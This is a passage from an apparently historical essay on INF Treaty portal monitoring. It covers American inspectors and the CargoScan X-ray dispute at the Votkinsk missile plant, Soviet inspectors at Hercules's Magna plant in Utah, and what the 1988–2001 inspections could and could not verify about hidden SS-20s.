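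On the first day, the inspectors began to patrol the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and check every vehicle that came out. On patrol, they looked for damage to the fence and for signs that someone had moved an object over or through it. The plant had closed its other exit, so all traffic used one gate, which had one railway line and one road. Four people were on duty at a time, and American policy required inspectors to work in pairs. Aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency and after the Soviets had told the inspectors.

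By June 1989 the Americans had installed traffic lights, barriers, television cameras and infrared profilers at the gate. A profiler was a set of lights and sensors beside the road or track. A passing vehicle blocked some of the beams, and a computer used the pattern to work out the vehicle's dimensions and compare them with those of an SS-20. Wire loops in the ground set off an alarm in the inspectors' control room whenever a vehicle approached.

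For the first sixteen months, Englund and Colonel George Connell of the Marine Corps alternated as site commander every three or four weeks. Connell told the Boston Globe that he was "paid to be skeptical". The Federation of American Scientists reports that most of the team worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, whose 23 employees on site included engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Soviet builders put up three dormitories and an office block for the team. In January 1989 ten American cargo flights brought furnishings and equipment to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, where the temperature was about −39°C.

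Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, also worked shifts at the gate. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, she described 12-hour shifts, several times a week, in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Many of the medical problems she treated were sports injuries. Anyone who wanted to leave the compound had to ask 24 hours ahead, and the Soviets often refused. When they agreed, they sent an escort. The Americans still had some contact with their hosts. The Moscow Times reports that at least half a dozen marriages began at the site, where the Soviet Defence Ministry had employed a group of young women as interpreters.

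### What the inspectors did at the gate

The Soviets had to announce any long vehicle at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. They also had to declare whether it carried a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* set the threshold for a long vehicle at 14 metres, measured along the railcar or the lorry's cargo section.

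| Vehicle leaving the plant | What happened at the gate |
|---|---|
| Shorter than 14 metres | The profiler measured it as it passed, and it drove on |
| 14 metres or longer, declared to carry no missile of SS-20 size or larger | The Soviets opened it, and had to show that any container large enough for an SS-20 did not hold one |
| 14 metres or longer, declared to carry such a missile | The Soviets opened it, and the inspectors measured the canister and, from March 1990, X-rayed part of it. Up to eight times a year they could also look inside the canister |

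The treaty also allowed the inspectors to weigh vehicles. In the memorandum, the two sides dropped weighing and agreed that the Soviets would open every vehicle above the threshold. Either government could bring back weighing with six months' notice, once both had agreed on the equipment.

The size threshold for inspecting vehicles suited complete missiles, and the Soviet Union said it always moved the SS-20 as a complete missile. A separate second stage, less than three metres long, could have left in an ordinary lorry without anyone looking inside. Whoever received it would still have needed a first stage and a secret place to assemble the missile.

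A railcar sometimes had to leave the plant just to turn round. The Soviets did not want a full inspection each time, so under the rules, two inspectors went with it and watched it until it was back inside the gate.

At the end of each month, the American team leader wrote a report in English and Russian, which both sides signed. It listed the number of missiles of SS-20 size or larger that had left the plant and the measurements of their canisters.

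### Eight canisters a year

Until the X-ray machine was working, the inspectors could see a missile only by opening its canister, which they were allowed to do eight times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 missiles left the plant in a year and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random. If one of the 80 canisters held an SS-20, they had a 10 per cent chance of opening it.

If ten of the 80 canisters held SS-20s, the first one opened had a 70/80 chance of being legal. If it was, the second had a 69/79 chance, and so on down to 63/73 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives a 33 per cent chance of finding no SS-20s, and so a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one.

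| SS-20s among 80 shipments | Chance that eight random openings find at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 91% |

The openings were therefore a reasonable safeguard against large-scale cheating but a poor one against an occasional missile. If the plant had shipped one SS-20 a year for thirteen years, the inspectors would have had about a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the Soviet Union would have gained only thirteen missiles.

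Choosing at random was also harder in practice than in the calculation. Railcars came out one at a time, and the inspectors had to decide about each one without knowing how many would follow. Soviet staff opened the canisters, so they knew how many openings were left. The inspectors had good reason to keep at least one in reserve, because if they had used the eighth opening in January, the plant could have shipped an SS-20 with no risk of an opening until the new treaty year began in June.

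Inspectors could not see the whole missile even when a canister was opened. Soviet staff moved the railcar into a special building and took off the front of the canister, but left the missile inside. Lajoie said it was difficult to see past the third stage to the second, which concerned him most. The Americans wanted to insert an optical instrument to measure the second stage. In December 1989 the two governments had promised to agree on an instrument but had not yet done so. The percentages in the table are correct only if an inspector who looked at an SS-20 would recognise it, and an inspector might not have recognised one in a sleeve.

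### An X-ray machine for railcars

The Americans responded with CargoScan, a machine that could X-ray every missile railcar. In the example of 80 shipments, this would raise the chance of examining a single illegal missile from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, provided the machine worked each time. CargoScan could also expose a missile hidden in a sleeve, because its X-rays passed through the railcar, the canister and the outer parts of the missile.

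CargoScan, an X-ray scanner, stood on a railway spur beside the gate. Its linear accelerator produced much more penetrating X-rays than a hospital machine does and sent them across the track in a vertical fan about a centimetre wide at the railcar. Detectors on the far side recorded how much came through. A cable pulled the railcar past at 15 or 18 centimetres a second, depending on the frequency of the power supply, and the scanner built up its picture one narrow strip at a time.

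The inspectors needed to measure one stage, and the Soviets did not want them to see anything else, so the Memorandum of Agreement limited both the length and the height of the X-ray image. The image covered the 3.07-metre cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, and the X-ray beam needed to be on for only about 20 seconds. The image left out a band 1.39 metres high through the centre of the missile, presumably to hide the design of the motor, so the inspectors saw only a strip along the top and another along the bottom.

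Those strips were enough to indicate the length of the stage. The ends of the motor casing were curved, and the picture had to include the four points where the curves met the edges of the hidden band. The distance between these points along the missile indicated the stage's length. One dot in the picture represented about 7 millimetres, so a difference of 20 centimetres would have been more than 20 dots wide and easy to notice.

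The Soviets could check in several ways that the Americans kept within these limits. They marked the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should be turned on and off, and could shield the parts of the missile that the Americans were not allowed to scan. They also fixed small radiation detectors to the railcar before each scan, and both sides read them afterwards. If the beam had gone outside the permitted area, the Americans had to erase the picture in front of the Soviets and start again. The Americans could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviets first.

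However, a railcar could leave without a scan if CargoScan broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours. This kept unreliable American equipment from delaying the plant's shipments, but a cheat could have waited for a breakdown and then sent out an SS-20. The inspectors could still have opened the canister if they had not used up their allotted openings. If the Soviets had caused the breakdown, the railcar had to stay until the machine was working again.

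### Why the machine was late

The treaty required the Soviet Union to enable the Americans to set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, by December 1988. The traffic lights, cameras and profilers were in use by June 1989, but CargoScan was not. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish the building. The Americans then had to ship and test the machine before Soviet officials approved the equipment and operating procedures.

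Work went faster in the second half of 1989. All the modules were in place by mid-November, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Americans did not install the X-ray source until January 1990, after the two governments signed the Memorandum of Agreement. They tested it and declared it ready.

By then inspectors had been at the gate for a year and a half. At the illustrative rate of 80 a year, about 120 missiles would have left without a scan. The American government had always called CargoScan critical and did not consider its monitoring fully operational without it. Treaty opponents in Washington, including Senator Jesse Helms, were citing the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the agreement.

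### The commission that wrote the rules

The Special Verification Commission, which met in Geneva, set the detailed rules for CargoScan. The treaty made it responsible for resolving questions about compliance and agreeing on measures to make the treaty work better. Either government could call a meeting. The commission consisted of an American and a Soviet delegation, whose leaders took turns as chair. It had no neutral member to break a deadlock, so it could make decisions only when both governments agreed.

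The commission first met on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty entered into force. It had to work out its own rules while inspections were already under way, and signed them on 20 December. By then, the Federation of American Scientists reports, inspectors had carried out more than 200 inspections under provisional procedures. The commission's discussions were confidential, but the documents it produced were normally public.

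The second task made the commission a kind of rule-making body. Under the inspection protocol, measures to improve how the protocol worked did not count as amendments to the treaty, so the two governments could adopt them without sending the treaty back to the Senate. Problems at the gates of the two plants took up much of the first eighteen months. Site commanders reported the problems to their governments, which instructed their delegations in Geneva, and new procedures resulted.

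The most important result was the Memorandum of Agreement, which Ambassadors Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov signed on 21 December 1989. It has six annexes, and monitoring at the two plants received more attention than any other subject. The annexes identify much of the equipment by model number and specify a telephone connection for the inspectors' sauna. If the teams at a plant found a better way to do something, they and their hosts could agree to use it provisionally until the commission approved it.

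The Memorandum of Agreement left some questions about CargoScan open. The two sides still had to choose between two kinds of radiation detector for checking the edges of the beam, and had three months after installation to finish testing them. When they installed the machine, they also had to agree on how to judge whether it was to blame for a poor picture. The memorandum did not specify who would decide that CargoScan was ready to use.

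### The railcar that waited eight days

In late February 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk objected to the way the Americans planned to use the X-ray machine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they were concerned about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point and argued that the treaty and the new memorandum already gave him the right to scan, but the Soviets disagreed.

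On Thursday 1 March the Soviets announced that a missile was coming out. The railcar passed through the gate, and the inspectors climbed in to measure the canister. The lights failed for a moment, and one inspector, Justin Lifflander, stood in the dark, smelling fresh paint and wondering whether the diplomats would find a compromise. Lifflander (2015), later the business editor of a Moscow newspaper, described the events 25 years afterwards in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times.

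Peterson then asked for a scan. The Soviets refused to move the railcar to CargoScan because they had not agreed that the machine was ready. The two sides decided to leave the railcar in the climate-controlled inspection building, inside the American compound, while their governments discussed the problem.

The missile stayed there for eight days. The Soviet Defence Ministry had told the plant it would have to pay fines for late delivery. Soviet staff told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would like to contribute.

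On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that they would take the railcar away at once and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its right under the treaty. He called for photographs and asked to see inside the canister, using one of the year's eight openings. Soviet staff removed the cover, and the inspectors shone their torches along the missile. They saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more missiles left the same day, after the inspectors measured their canisters by hand and objected to the missing scans.

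Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, and the two governments agreed to send experts to the plant. George Look, who represented the US Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the Soviets. They spent five days going through the technical problems with Peterson, Connell and the plant's representative, Anatoly Tomilov.

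The experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles leaving the plant.

### An official history and an inspector's memory

Both accounts are American, and they agree on the main events but differ in tone and some details. The official history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the Soviet action on 9 March extremely serious. Lifflander treats the episode as a low point in an otherwise good relationship. He remembers Americans and Soviets guarding the railcar together, with the Soviet soldiers' rifles on the floor while everyone threw a foam football around.

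Lifflander also corrects a story from the time by the newspaper columnists Evans and Novak, who wrote that Soviet guards drew pistols on unarmed American technicians. He says that two soldiers with Kalashnikovs always accompanied a missile and never pointed their weapons at anyone.

The order of events on 9 March is less certain. In the official history, the Soviets first announced that the railcar was leaving, and Peterson then asked them to open the canister. In Lifflander's version, the canister was opened first, and the plant insisted that the missile leave only after the Americans had seen it. The order affects how the Soviet action looks. The official history is probably the safer guide on this point because it was compiled much closer to the events and describes the formal steps in more detail. It also records the two other missiles that left that day, which Lifflander's article omits.

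Lifflander gives more detail on Soviet motives, saying that the Soviets worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what they might reveal about its design. The first worry looks weak because, at the agreed speed and power, any one part of the railcar would have received about a tenth of a rad (a unit of radiation dose), much less than a patient receives from a typical CT scan. A railcar that got stuck with the beam on would have received more, so the Soviets had some reason to ask about safety procedures.

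The worry about design secrets was more substantial, and it may also explain the objection to magnetic tape. Analysts can reprocess a recording to look for details that a paper print does not show. The Soviets would also have wanted to be sure that no tape kept a picture the Americans had promised to erase.

According to Lifflander, the Americans decided to call the incident an "ambiguity", the treaty's term for an unresolved question, rather than a violation. That choice probably helped the experts settle the matter in a few weeks. The term was also fair, because the Americans' legal case was less clear than Peterson's declaration suggests.

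### Who was right about the machine

The treaty plainly gave the United States the right to make images of missiles leaving Votkinsk. In December 1989, the Soviet Union had accepted the imaging machine by name, along with its beam strength and the limits of its image. The memorandum also let the Americans store images permanently at the site, and its equipment list for their control room included magnetic-tape drives. It did not expressly postpone scanning until every remaining detail had been settled.

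But the Soviets could argue that some required steps were incomplete. The three-month period for testing the radiation detectors was still running on 1 March because the Americans had installed the X-ray source only in January. The memorandum also required the Americans to discuss their operating manuals with the Soviets before using them. The official history itself lists Soviet approval of the equipment and procedures among the steps required before scanning.

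The Soviets had a weaker case on 9 March than on 1 March. Refusing to use a disputed machine for a week was a way of asking for more talks. By sending out three missiles without a scan and announcing that more would follow, they imposed their own position for as long as the dispute lasted. The inspectors could protest, but as unarmed guests they could not stop a train.

It would have been difficult to avoid all this by settling the procedures before the leaders signed the treaty in 1987. The negotiators were already struggling to finish, and they could hardly have written exact rules for a machine that nobody had yet adapted to the SS-25. Insisting on such rules might have delayed the whole treaty over one piece of equipment. While the inspectors waited, they could still measure every canister and open eight a year, and the missile they saw on 9 March appeared to be legal.

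Postponing the details still put the United States at a disadvantage. Before the treaty was signed, both governments had to agree on verification to get the treaty they wanted. Afterwards, the Soviet Union could continue to ship SS-25s while the talks went on, and the United States had to manage without its most important instrument. Delay became expensive for the plant only when a missile was stuck in the American compound and the fines began to grow.

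The negotiators could have reduced this problem by agreeing on how to treat missiles while the machine was not ready. They eventually wrote such a rule for breakdowns, with a four-hour limit. They might also have required that, until CargoScan came into use, the Soviets open the canister of every missile that left unscanned, with these openings not counted against the eight allowed each year. This would have given the inspectors a stronger check from the start and the Soviets a reason to get the X-ray machine working.

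## Hosting Soviet inspectors at a private plant in Utah

Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna in July 1988 to watch for Pershing II rocket motors, which the plant no longer made. Hercules, a private company, had built them at its Plant No. 1 from 1982 until June 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The plant still made other motors, but the United States had no counterpart to the SS-25.

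The treaty had a separate rule to keep the monitoring reciprocal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a country that assembled no missile resembling a banned one had to accept resident inspectors at one agreed plant that had once made banned missiles.

### What reciprocity bought

Monitoring at Magna was a weak check on American missile production. The Soviets could watch only Plant No. 1, one of several rocket motor plants in Hercules's larger Bacchus Works complex. Their presence made it hard to restart Pershing production at the plant with the most recent experience, but if the United States had wanted to cheat, it could have made the motors somewhere else.

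The United States benefited mainly from its access to Votkinsk. A treaty that put foreign inspectors outside a Soviet factory and none outside an American one would have been hard to defend in Moscow, though the Soviets might have accepted less than an equal right because they had proposed much of the monitoring method. The exchange served the American government well, but Hercules bore much of the inconvenience.

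### Preparing a working factory

No other American defence plant had Soviet inspectors permanently at its gates. Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, who led the On-Site Inspection Agency's small detachment at Magna, had a few months to prepare the site with Hercules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they put a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where Hercules had made the Pershing motors. The fence marked the boundary the Soviets would patrol and separated the area from the company's other defence work.

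The United States also built a new road out of the plant. Any vehicle that could hold the longest stage of a Pershing II had to leave by this road, while smaller vehicles could use two other exits. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week, and the Soviets had the right to check each one as it left.

Every employee and senior manager received training on the treaty and security. A week before the inspectors were due, Lajoie praised the company's cooperation after what the official history calls "a difficult start". He told local reporters that American escorts would always accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

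### The legal position of a private owner

The treaty bound the American government, which had to meet its obligations on a private company's property. *Arms Control Inspection* (Koplow, 1988) describes the Fourth Amendment as a limit on what the United States could promise in a treaty. Koplow argued that many inspection procedures were lawful, some would need a warrant, and others would be unconstitutional even with one.

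The arrangements at Magna avoided much of this difficulty. Inspectors never entered the plant. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* also exempted passenger cars and minibuses from the checks at the two smaller exits, so many workers could drive home without a Soviet officer examining their cars.

In its account of the preparations, the official history describes cooperation between Hercules and Szatkowski's detachment, which included contract specialists, but mentions no statute, warrant or payment that covered the company. The legal basis was therefore most likely the company's consent, perhaps backed by government contracts. As a maker of military rocket motors, Hercules had an obvious commercial reason to agree.

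American law later became more explicit. For routine inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons, the government must get a warrant from a judge if the owner refuses consent, and must explain to the judge why the inspectors chose that site (Justia, *Sec. 6725*). Many more companies faced inspection under that treaty. Arms control had rarely affected private industry before then, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) cites the INF missile plants as one of the few exceptions.

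The INF inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gave a plant owner some protection. Inspectors could not interfere with work in progress and had to avoid delaying it unnecessarily. The escorts had to include representatives of the plant. If the two governments agreed to demolish or rebuild an existing structure for the monitoring system, the inspecting side had to pay compensation, but the protocol did not require the money to go to the owner. It also provided no payment for staff time or delayed shipments.

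The treaty offered even less protection for trade secrets. Inspectors could not disclose what they learned without their own government's permission. This rule might have kept information about Hercules out of the newspapers, but the Soviet government could still pass it to its missile designers. The inspectors also had diplomatic immunity, so the company could not easily have sued one of them, though the United States could have sent an offender home.

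### Checking the lorries

Colonel Anatoly Samarin's team of 22 waited until 5 July to start, out of respect for the American holiday on the 4th. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and patrolled the fence on foot at random times. At first they relied on their eyes, a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod.

The Soviet inspectors' data collection centre arrived by air from the Soviet Union in late July as four prefabricated modules, along with two small booths for the plant's other exits. American officials examined everything at the airport. By mid-October the inspectors were working from the new building, although some of the equipment took longer to install.

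The memorandum of December 1989 set out a procedure much like the one at Votkinsk. The Americans gave the same advance notice and declared whether a large vehicle carried a missile stage. The vehicle stopped at a red light, and the inspectors measured it by television camera or by hand. They could look at and measure any declared stage. If the Americans had not declared one, the inspectors could look inside the vehicle and measure the cargo to make sure it was not a Pershing first stage. When they were satisfied, they turned the light green.

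At the other two exits, infrared sensors compared each vehicle's length and height with preset values and alerted the inspectors if it was too big. The inspectors could then send the vehicle to the main gate.

Rocket propellant made some of this work dangerous. Inspectors wore anti-static suits to examine motors, presumably because a spark could have set one off. Lorries carrying nitroglycerin or other explosives passed without stopping. The Soviets could measure each type of lorry once, which was enough to show whether it could hold a Pershing stage, and after that they only identified it as it went by.

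### From 3.68 metres to 3.25

In the first year, the inspectors looked for stages or other cargo at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The missile's second stage was shorter, so it could have left the plant uninspected. The memorandum reduced the minimum length to 3.25 metres and left the diameter unchanged.

Lowering the length limit from 3.68 to 3.25 metres could only add to the number of vehicles that the inspectors opened. A lorry with a 12-foot (3.66-metre) cargo box, for example, would have been exempt under the old limit but not under the new one. The size of the increase depended on how many vehicles fell between the two limits. If, in a hypothetical week, 100 vehicles had cargo spaces at least 3.68 metres long and another 20 had spaces between 3.25 and 3.68 metres, all of them wide enough to qualify, the number to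 open would have risen from 100 to 120. This is an increase of 20 per cent, from a 12 per cent reduction in the limit.

Another change in the memorandum may have added inspections. Under the treaty, a vehicle was subject to closer inspection only if it was both large enough and heavy enough to carry a Pershing stage, so a large but empty lorry could have been exempt. The two sides dropped weighing at Magna, as they did at Votkinsk, and the inspectors could then look into every vehicle above the size limit.

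The memorandum does not explain the shorter length. Measurement error seems too small to account for the 43-centimetre reduction, since elsewhere the two sides accepted errors of up to 3 per cent, or about 11 centimetres on a Pershing stage. The Soviets may have wanted to catch a motor that was shorter than a finished stage because Hercules had shipped it without some of its end fittings.

### Open motors instead of X-rays

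The Soviets reserved the right to install an imaging machine at Magna, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, but did not install one. Instead, the Americans agreed in the memorandum to let Soviet inspectors see and measure every stage above the size limit that left the plant. This gave the Soviets a fuller view of American rocket motors than the Americans got of the SS-25 with their X-ray machine.

Either side could cancel this arrangement. The Soviets could then have installed a machine, but they would have kept the right to see every stage for at least nine months and until the machine was working. The Americans had no such guarantee at Votkinsk when CargoScan was late. The United States could presumably offer this guarantee more easily at Magna, because the outside of a motor revealed less than an opened canister containing a complete missile.

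### Neighbours under escort

Thirteen schoolchildren from Magna met the Soviet team at the airport with a welcome banner, according to Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors*. The children had also folded 1,000 paper cranes as a symbol of peace. Time had described the town, with its nine bars and roughly a dozen churches, as "unfazed" by the prospect of Soviet neighbours. The American detachment soon received invitations for the inspectors, and the Soviet team chief decided which to accept. That summer the inspectors spoke to service clubs and business groups and went to sports events. American escorts always accompanied them and did not allow visits to private homes.

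The inspectors first lived in rented flats in Salt Lake City. They chose a five-acre site in West Jordan, eight miles from the plant, for their permanent housing. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the American government built them a complex there with a clubhouse, swimming pool, spa and tennis court. It cost $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each of the 30 residents, and the Soviet side had to pay for it.

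Some American officials worried about spying. In early 1988 Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviets would send trained intelligence agents while the United States sent hired technicians. He was concerned about the defence companies within 31 miles (50 kilometres) of the site, where inspectors could travel for leisure. In the *Los Angeles Times* article "Increase in Espionage Feared", James Geer, head of the FBI's intelligence division, warned more generally that Moscow could use visiting delegations to make up for expelled personnel.

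Hatch was right about the Americans, since contractors filled most of the posts at Votkinsk. Medvedev's inspectors were mainly missile officers, who even without training as spies could have learned something from a rocket plant. But the rules limited what they could do. The United States could reject any proposed resident inspector, and inspectors needed their escorts' permission for leisure trips. Their cameras had fixed views agreed by both sides, and their patrol radios could use only one frequency. If equipment turned out to have a use unconnected with the treaty, the Soviets had to remove it from the country.

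### One site as a bargaining chip for the other

When Soviet inspectors raised a problem at Magna, American officials followed the treaty and tried to treat the inspectors as they wanted the Soviets to treat Americans at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials at Votkinsk often brought up conditions at Magna in their talks with Englund and Connell. The two colonels often flew to Utah to see those conditions for themselves when they returned to the United States. Vladimir Sadovnikov, the head of the Votkinsk production association, had visited Magna in February 1988, so he also knew what the Americans were offering.

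The results were close to equal in daily life but less so at the gates.

| Subject | Soviets at Magna | Americans at Votkinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent housing | Host built it, inspectors' government paid; occupied 18 April 1989 | Same terms; occupied about two weeks earlier |
| Direct telephone lines to their embassy | Two, at the host's expense | Two, at the host's expense |
| Local transport | Host paid within 50 kilometres | Host paid within 50 kilometres |
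| Lighting at the gate | Supplied by the Americans as hosts | Supplied by the Americans as inspectors |
| Minimum size for opening a vehicle | Cargo space 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter | Railcar or cargo section 14 metres long |
| View of the missile or motor | Every large stage | X-ray of one stage, and eight opened canisters a year |

Reciprocity worked well for housing and telephones because both teams needed them. A host that provided poor flats could expect its own officers to get the same. Reciprocity also slowed planning, since a concession at one plant could lead to a demand for the same at the other.

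Magna was less useful to the Americans in the CargoScan dispute of March 1990. The Soviets had no X-ray machine there for the Americans to block. The Americans could have stopped showing them rocket motors, but the Soviets would have lost little, because the plant had given up Pershing work almost three years earlier. This imbalance between the plants had let the Americans gain access to Votkinsk while giving up little at Magna, but it also left them with little leverage.

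### The departure in 2001

By 2001 Alliant Techsystems owned Hercules's rocket business, and the inspectors, now Russian rather than Soviet, were still checking lorries for Pershing motors. Deseret News reported that the United States had relaxed the inspectors' travel rules over the years and now let them visit all of Utah's national parks with an escort. Hatch, who had been wary in 1988, said the monitoring had shown verification to be "the ultimate measure of any treaty".

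The newspaper also published the plans for the last week. Russian dignitaries would replace many of the regular inspectors. The Russians would lower their flag at Magna on 28 May and sign a final monthly report. A ceremony and a banquet would follow the next day, and most of the team would fly home on 30 May, a day before their right to stay ran out. The Russians asked for help finding charities to take their belongings, and the Boy Scouts claimed some.

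The data collection centre and the two booths went to Wendover, on Utah's western border, for storage. According to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*, they still contain the original Russian furniture and monitoring equipment.

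## What the inspections could and could not detect

By the time the inspections ended on 31 May 2001, American teams had carried out 851 of them and teams from the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The inspections produced very strong evidence that both sides destroyed the missiles they had declared, and fairly good evidence that the declared sites stayed free of banned missiles. Inspectors could say very little about whether anyone had kept undeclared missiles, and the treaty's American opponents concentrated on this limitation.

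### Thirteen years of inspections

The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) breaks the work down by type, up to June 1994.

| Type of inspection | By American teams | By Soviet and Russian teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

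The monitoring figures apparently count rotations of the resident teams at Votkinsk and Magna. The State Department must have counted these differently, because its Soviet total through 2001 is lower than the agency's through 1994. Excluding monitoring, the Americans had made 459 inspections by June 1994 and the Soviet side 275. Each could make 80 more short-notice visits before inspections ended, bringing the totals to at most 539 and 355. These totals are approximate, because the agency's official history gives lower numbers for baseline and elimination visits. The short-notice figure is easier to check because both sides had used every visit the treaty had allowed them by then.

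The State Department's fact sheet gives no cost. In 1988 planners expected the agency to need more than $120 million a year, which would come to about $1.6 billion over thirteen years. Actual American spending on INF inspections was probably lower, because the busiest work ended in 1991 and the quotas then fell. The planners' figure also excludes spending by the Soviet Union and the host countries.

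### The declared missiles and sites

In June 1988 the two sides declared 7,771 missiles, launchers and other items. The State Department's final count of items eliminated is also 7,771, of which 5,439 were Soviet and 2,332 American. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and had reliable measurements to check them against. Captain John Williams was the American who signed the report on the last SS-20 in May 1991. His team had measured the missile outside its canister three years earlier.

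To fake an elimination, the Soviets would have needed a dummy that matched those measurements, looked real through the open ends of the canister and exploded like a real missile. Leaving the real missile out of the declaration would have been much easier.

At the declared sites, inspectors could establish what was happening only on the days they visited, although Lajoie said after the first year that he knew "with great certitude" what was and was not going on there. Between visits, the United States relied on satellites and on the host's fear of another inspection, but a team choosing at random had only a 15 per cent chance of reaching a given Soviet site in a year, and later 8 per cent.

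The problems on record were minor. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997) describes an incident at Votkinsk involving a training missile for an intercontinental system and an empty canister, which broke several treaty provisions. Russia expressed regret, said the canister had left the plant because of a misunderstanding, and promised to prevent a repetition. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department official's review of American compliance reports since 1984, mentions early difficulties in carrying out the treaty but no hidden missile at a declared site. Careful cheating could have left the same record, but a government hiding missiles had little reason to put them where American inspectors could go.

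### How many SS-20s were there?

Senator Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, charged during the hearings in early 1988 that the Soviet Union was concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s. He based this on an estimate by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Administration officials replied that the CIA had a lower estimate and believed the Soviet declaration.

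The most detailed figures come from an article in the New York City Tribune of 4 February 1988, which relied on unnamed officials. A copy is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), a file of papers for a Senate hearing. The CIA withheld more than 200 pages of that file and some pages of a second CIA file, *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988).

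| Estimate | SS-20s | Compared with the 650 declared |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 | 50 to 100 fewer |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 | 50 more |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, 1988 | 950 | 300 more |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 | 350 to 550 more |

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. According to the Tribune, more than half of the analysts working on the question had accepted the figure of 950.

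Much of the disagreement seems to have been about spare missiles. A crew can reload a launcher and fire again, so counting launchers does not establish the number of missiles. The Pentagon assumed at least one spare for each launcher, which gave 800 to 900 missiles in the field, and added 200 to 300 in storage. The total, 1,000 to 1,200, matches the Defense Intelligence Agency's range exactly.

The Tribune also reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had pressed the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower the estimate before it endangered the treaty. Perroots reportedly refused because no new intelligence had come in. The paper's sources may well have wanted to damage the treaty, so there is reason for some caution about its account of the meeting. But the Christian Science Monitor also reported that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed.

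The Soviet declaration embarrassed the CIA and the State Department because it listed at least 50 more SS-20s than they had thought existed. This was some evidence of honesty, since a government planning to hide missiles would have little reason to reveal extra ones, although Moscow could not be sure what the Americans had counted. It also showed that American intelligence had missed at least 50 SS-20s and so could have missed others.

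If the draft estimate was right, the 300 undeclared missiles could have carried 900 warheads, compared with one on each of the 859 missiles the United States was giving up. Inspectors could not determine whether the undeclared missiles existed. They could count the missiles the Soviets showed them and later watch 654 SS-20s being destroyed, but they would have seen the same thing if another 300 had been hidden elsewhere.

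### What a hidden force would need

The administration did not claim that it could find every missile. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, said in December 1987 that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little military use because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to fire them or maintain their bases without the United States detecting it.

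Carlucci made the same point about testing to the senators. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, told Helms that he did not know whether the Soviets had extra missiles, but that any they had would soon become unreliable. In his Senate testimony, Nitze promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a militarily meaningful force (quoted in Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

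The argument that hidden missiles would have needed flight tests is weakest for the first few years. All 72 SS-20s that Soviet crews launched from Siberia in 1988 worked, so missiles hidden that year would probably have worked without further tests. Ten years later, the fuel would have been older and few of the crews would ever have fired one. A flight test over thousands of kilometres would have been hard to conceal, but training would have been easier to hide because crews could have practised some of the work in SS-25 units.

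General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander who opposed the treaty, unintentionally gave another reason not to worry about a hidden force. In an article reproduced in the second CIA file, he complained that the Soviets were giving up only about 3 per cent of their nuclear warheads and that almost all the others could strike Western Europe. If so, a few hundred hidden SS-20s would have added little to the danger. They would still have been a serious breach of the treaty, and their discovery would have made further agreements difficult.

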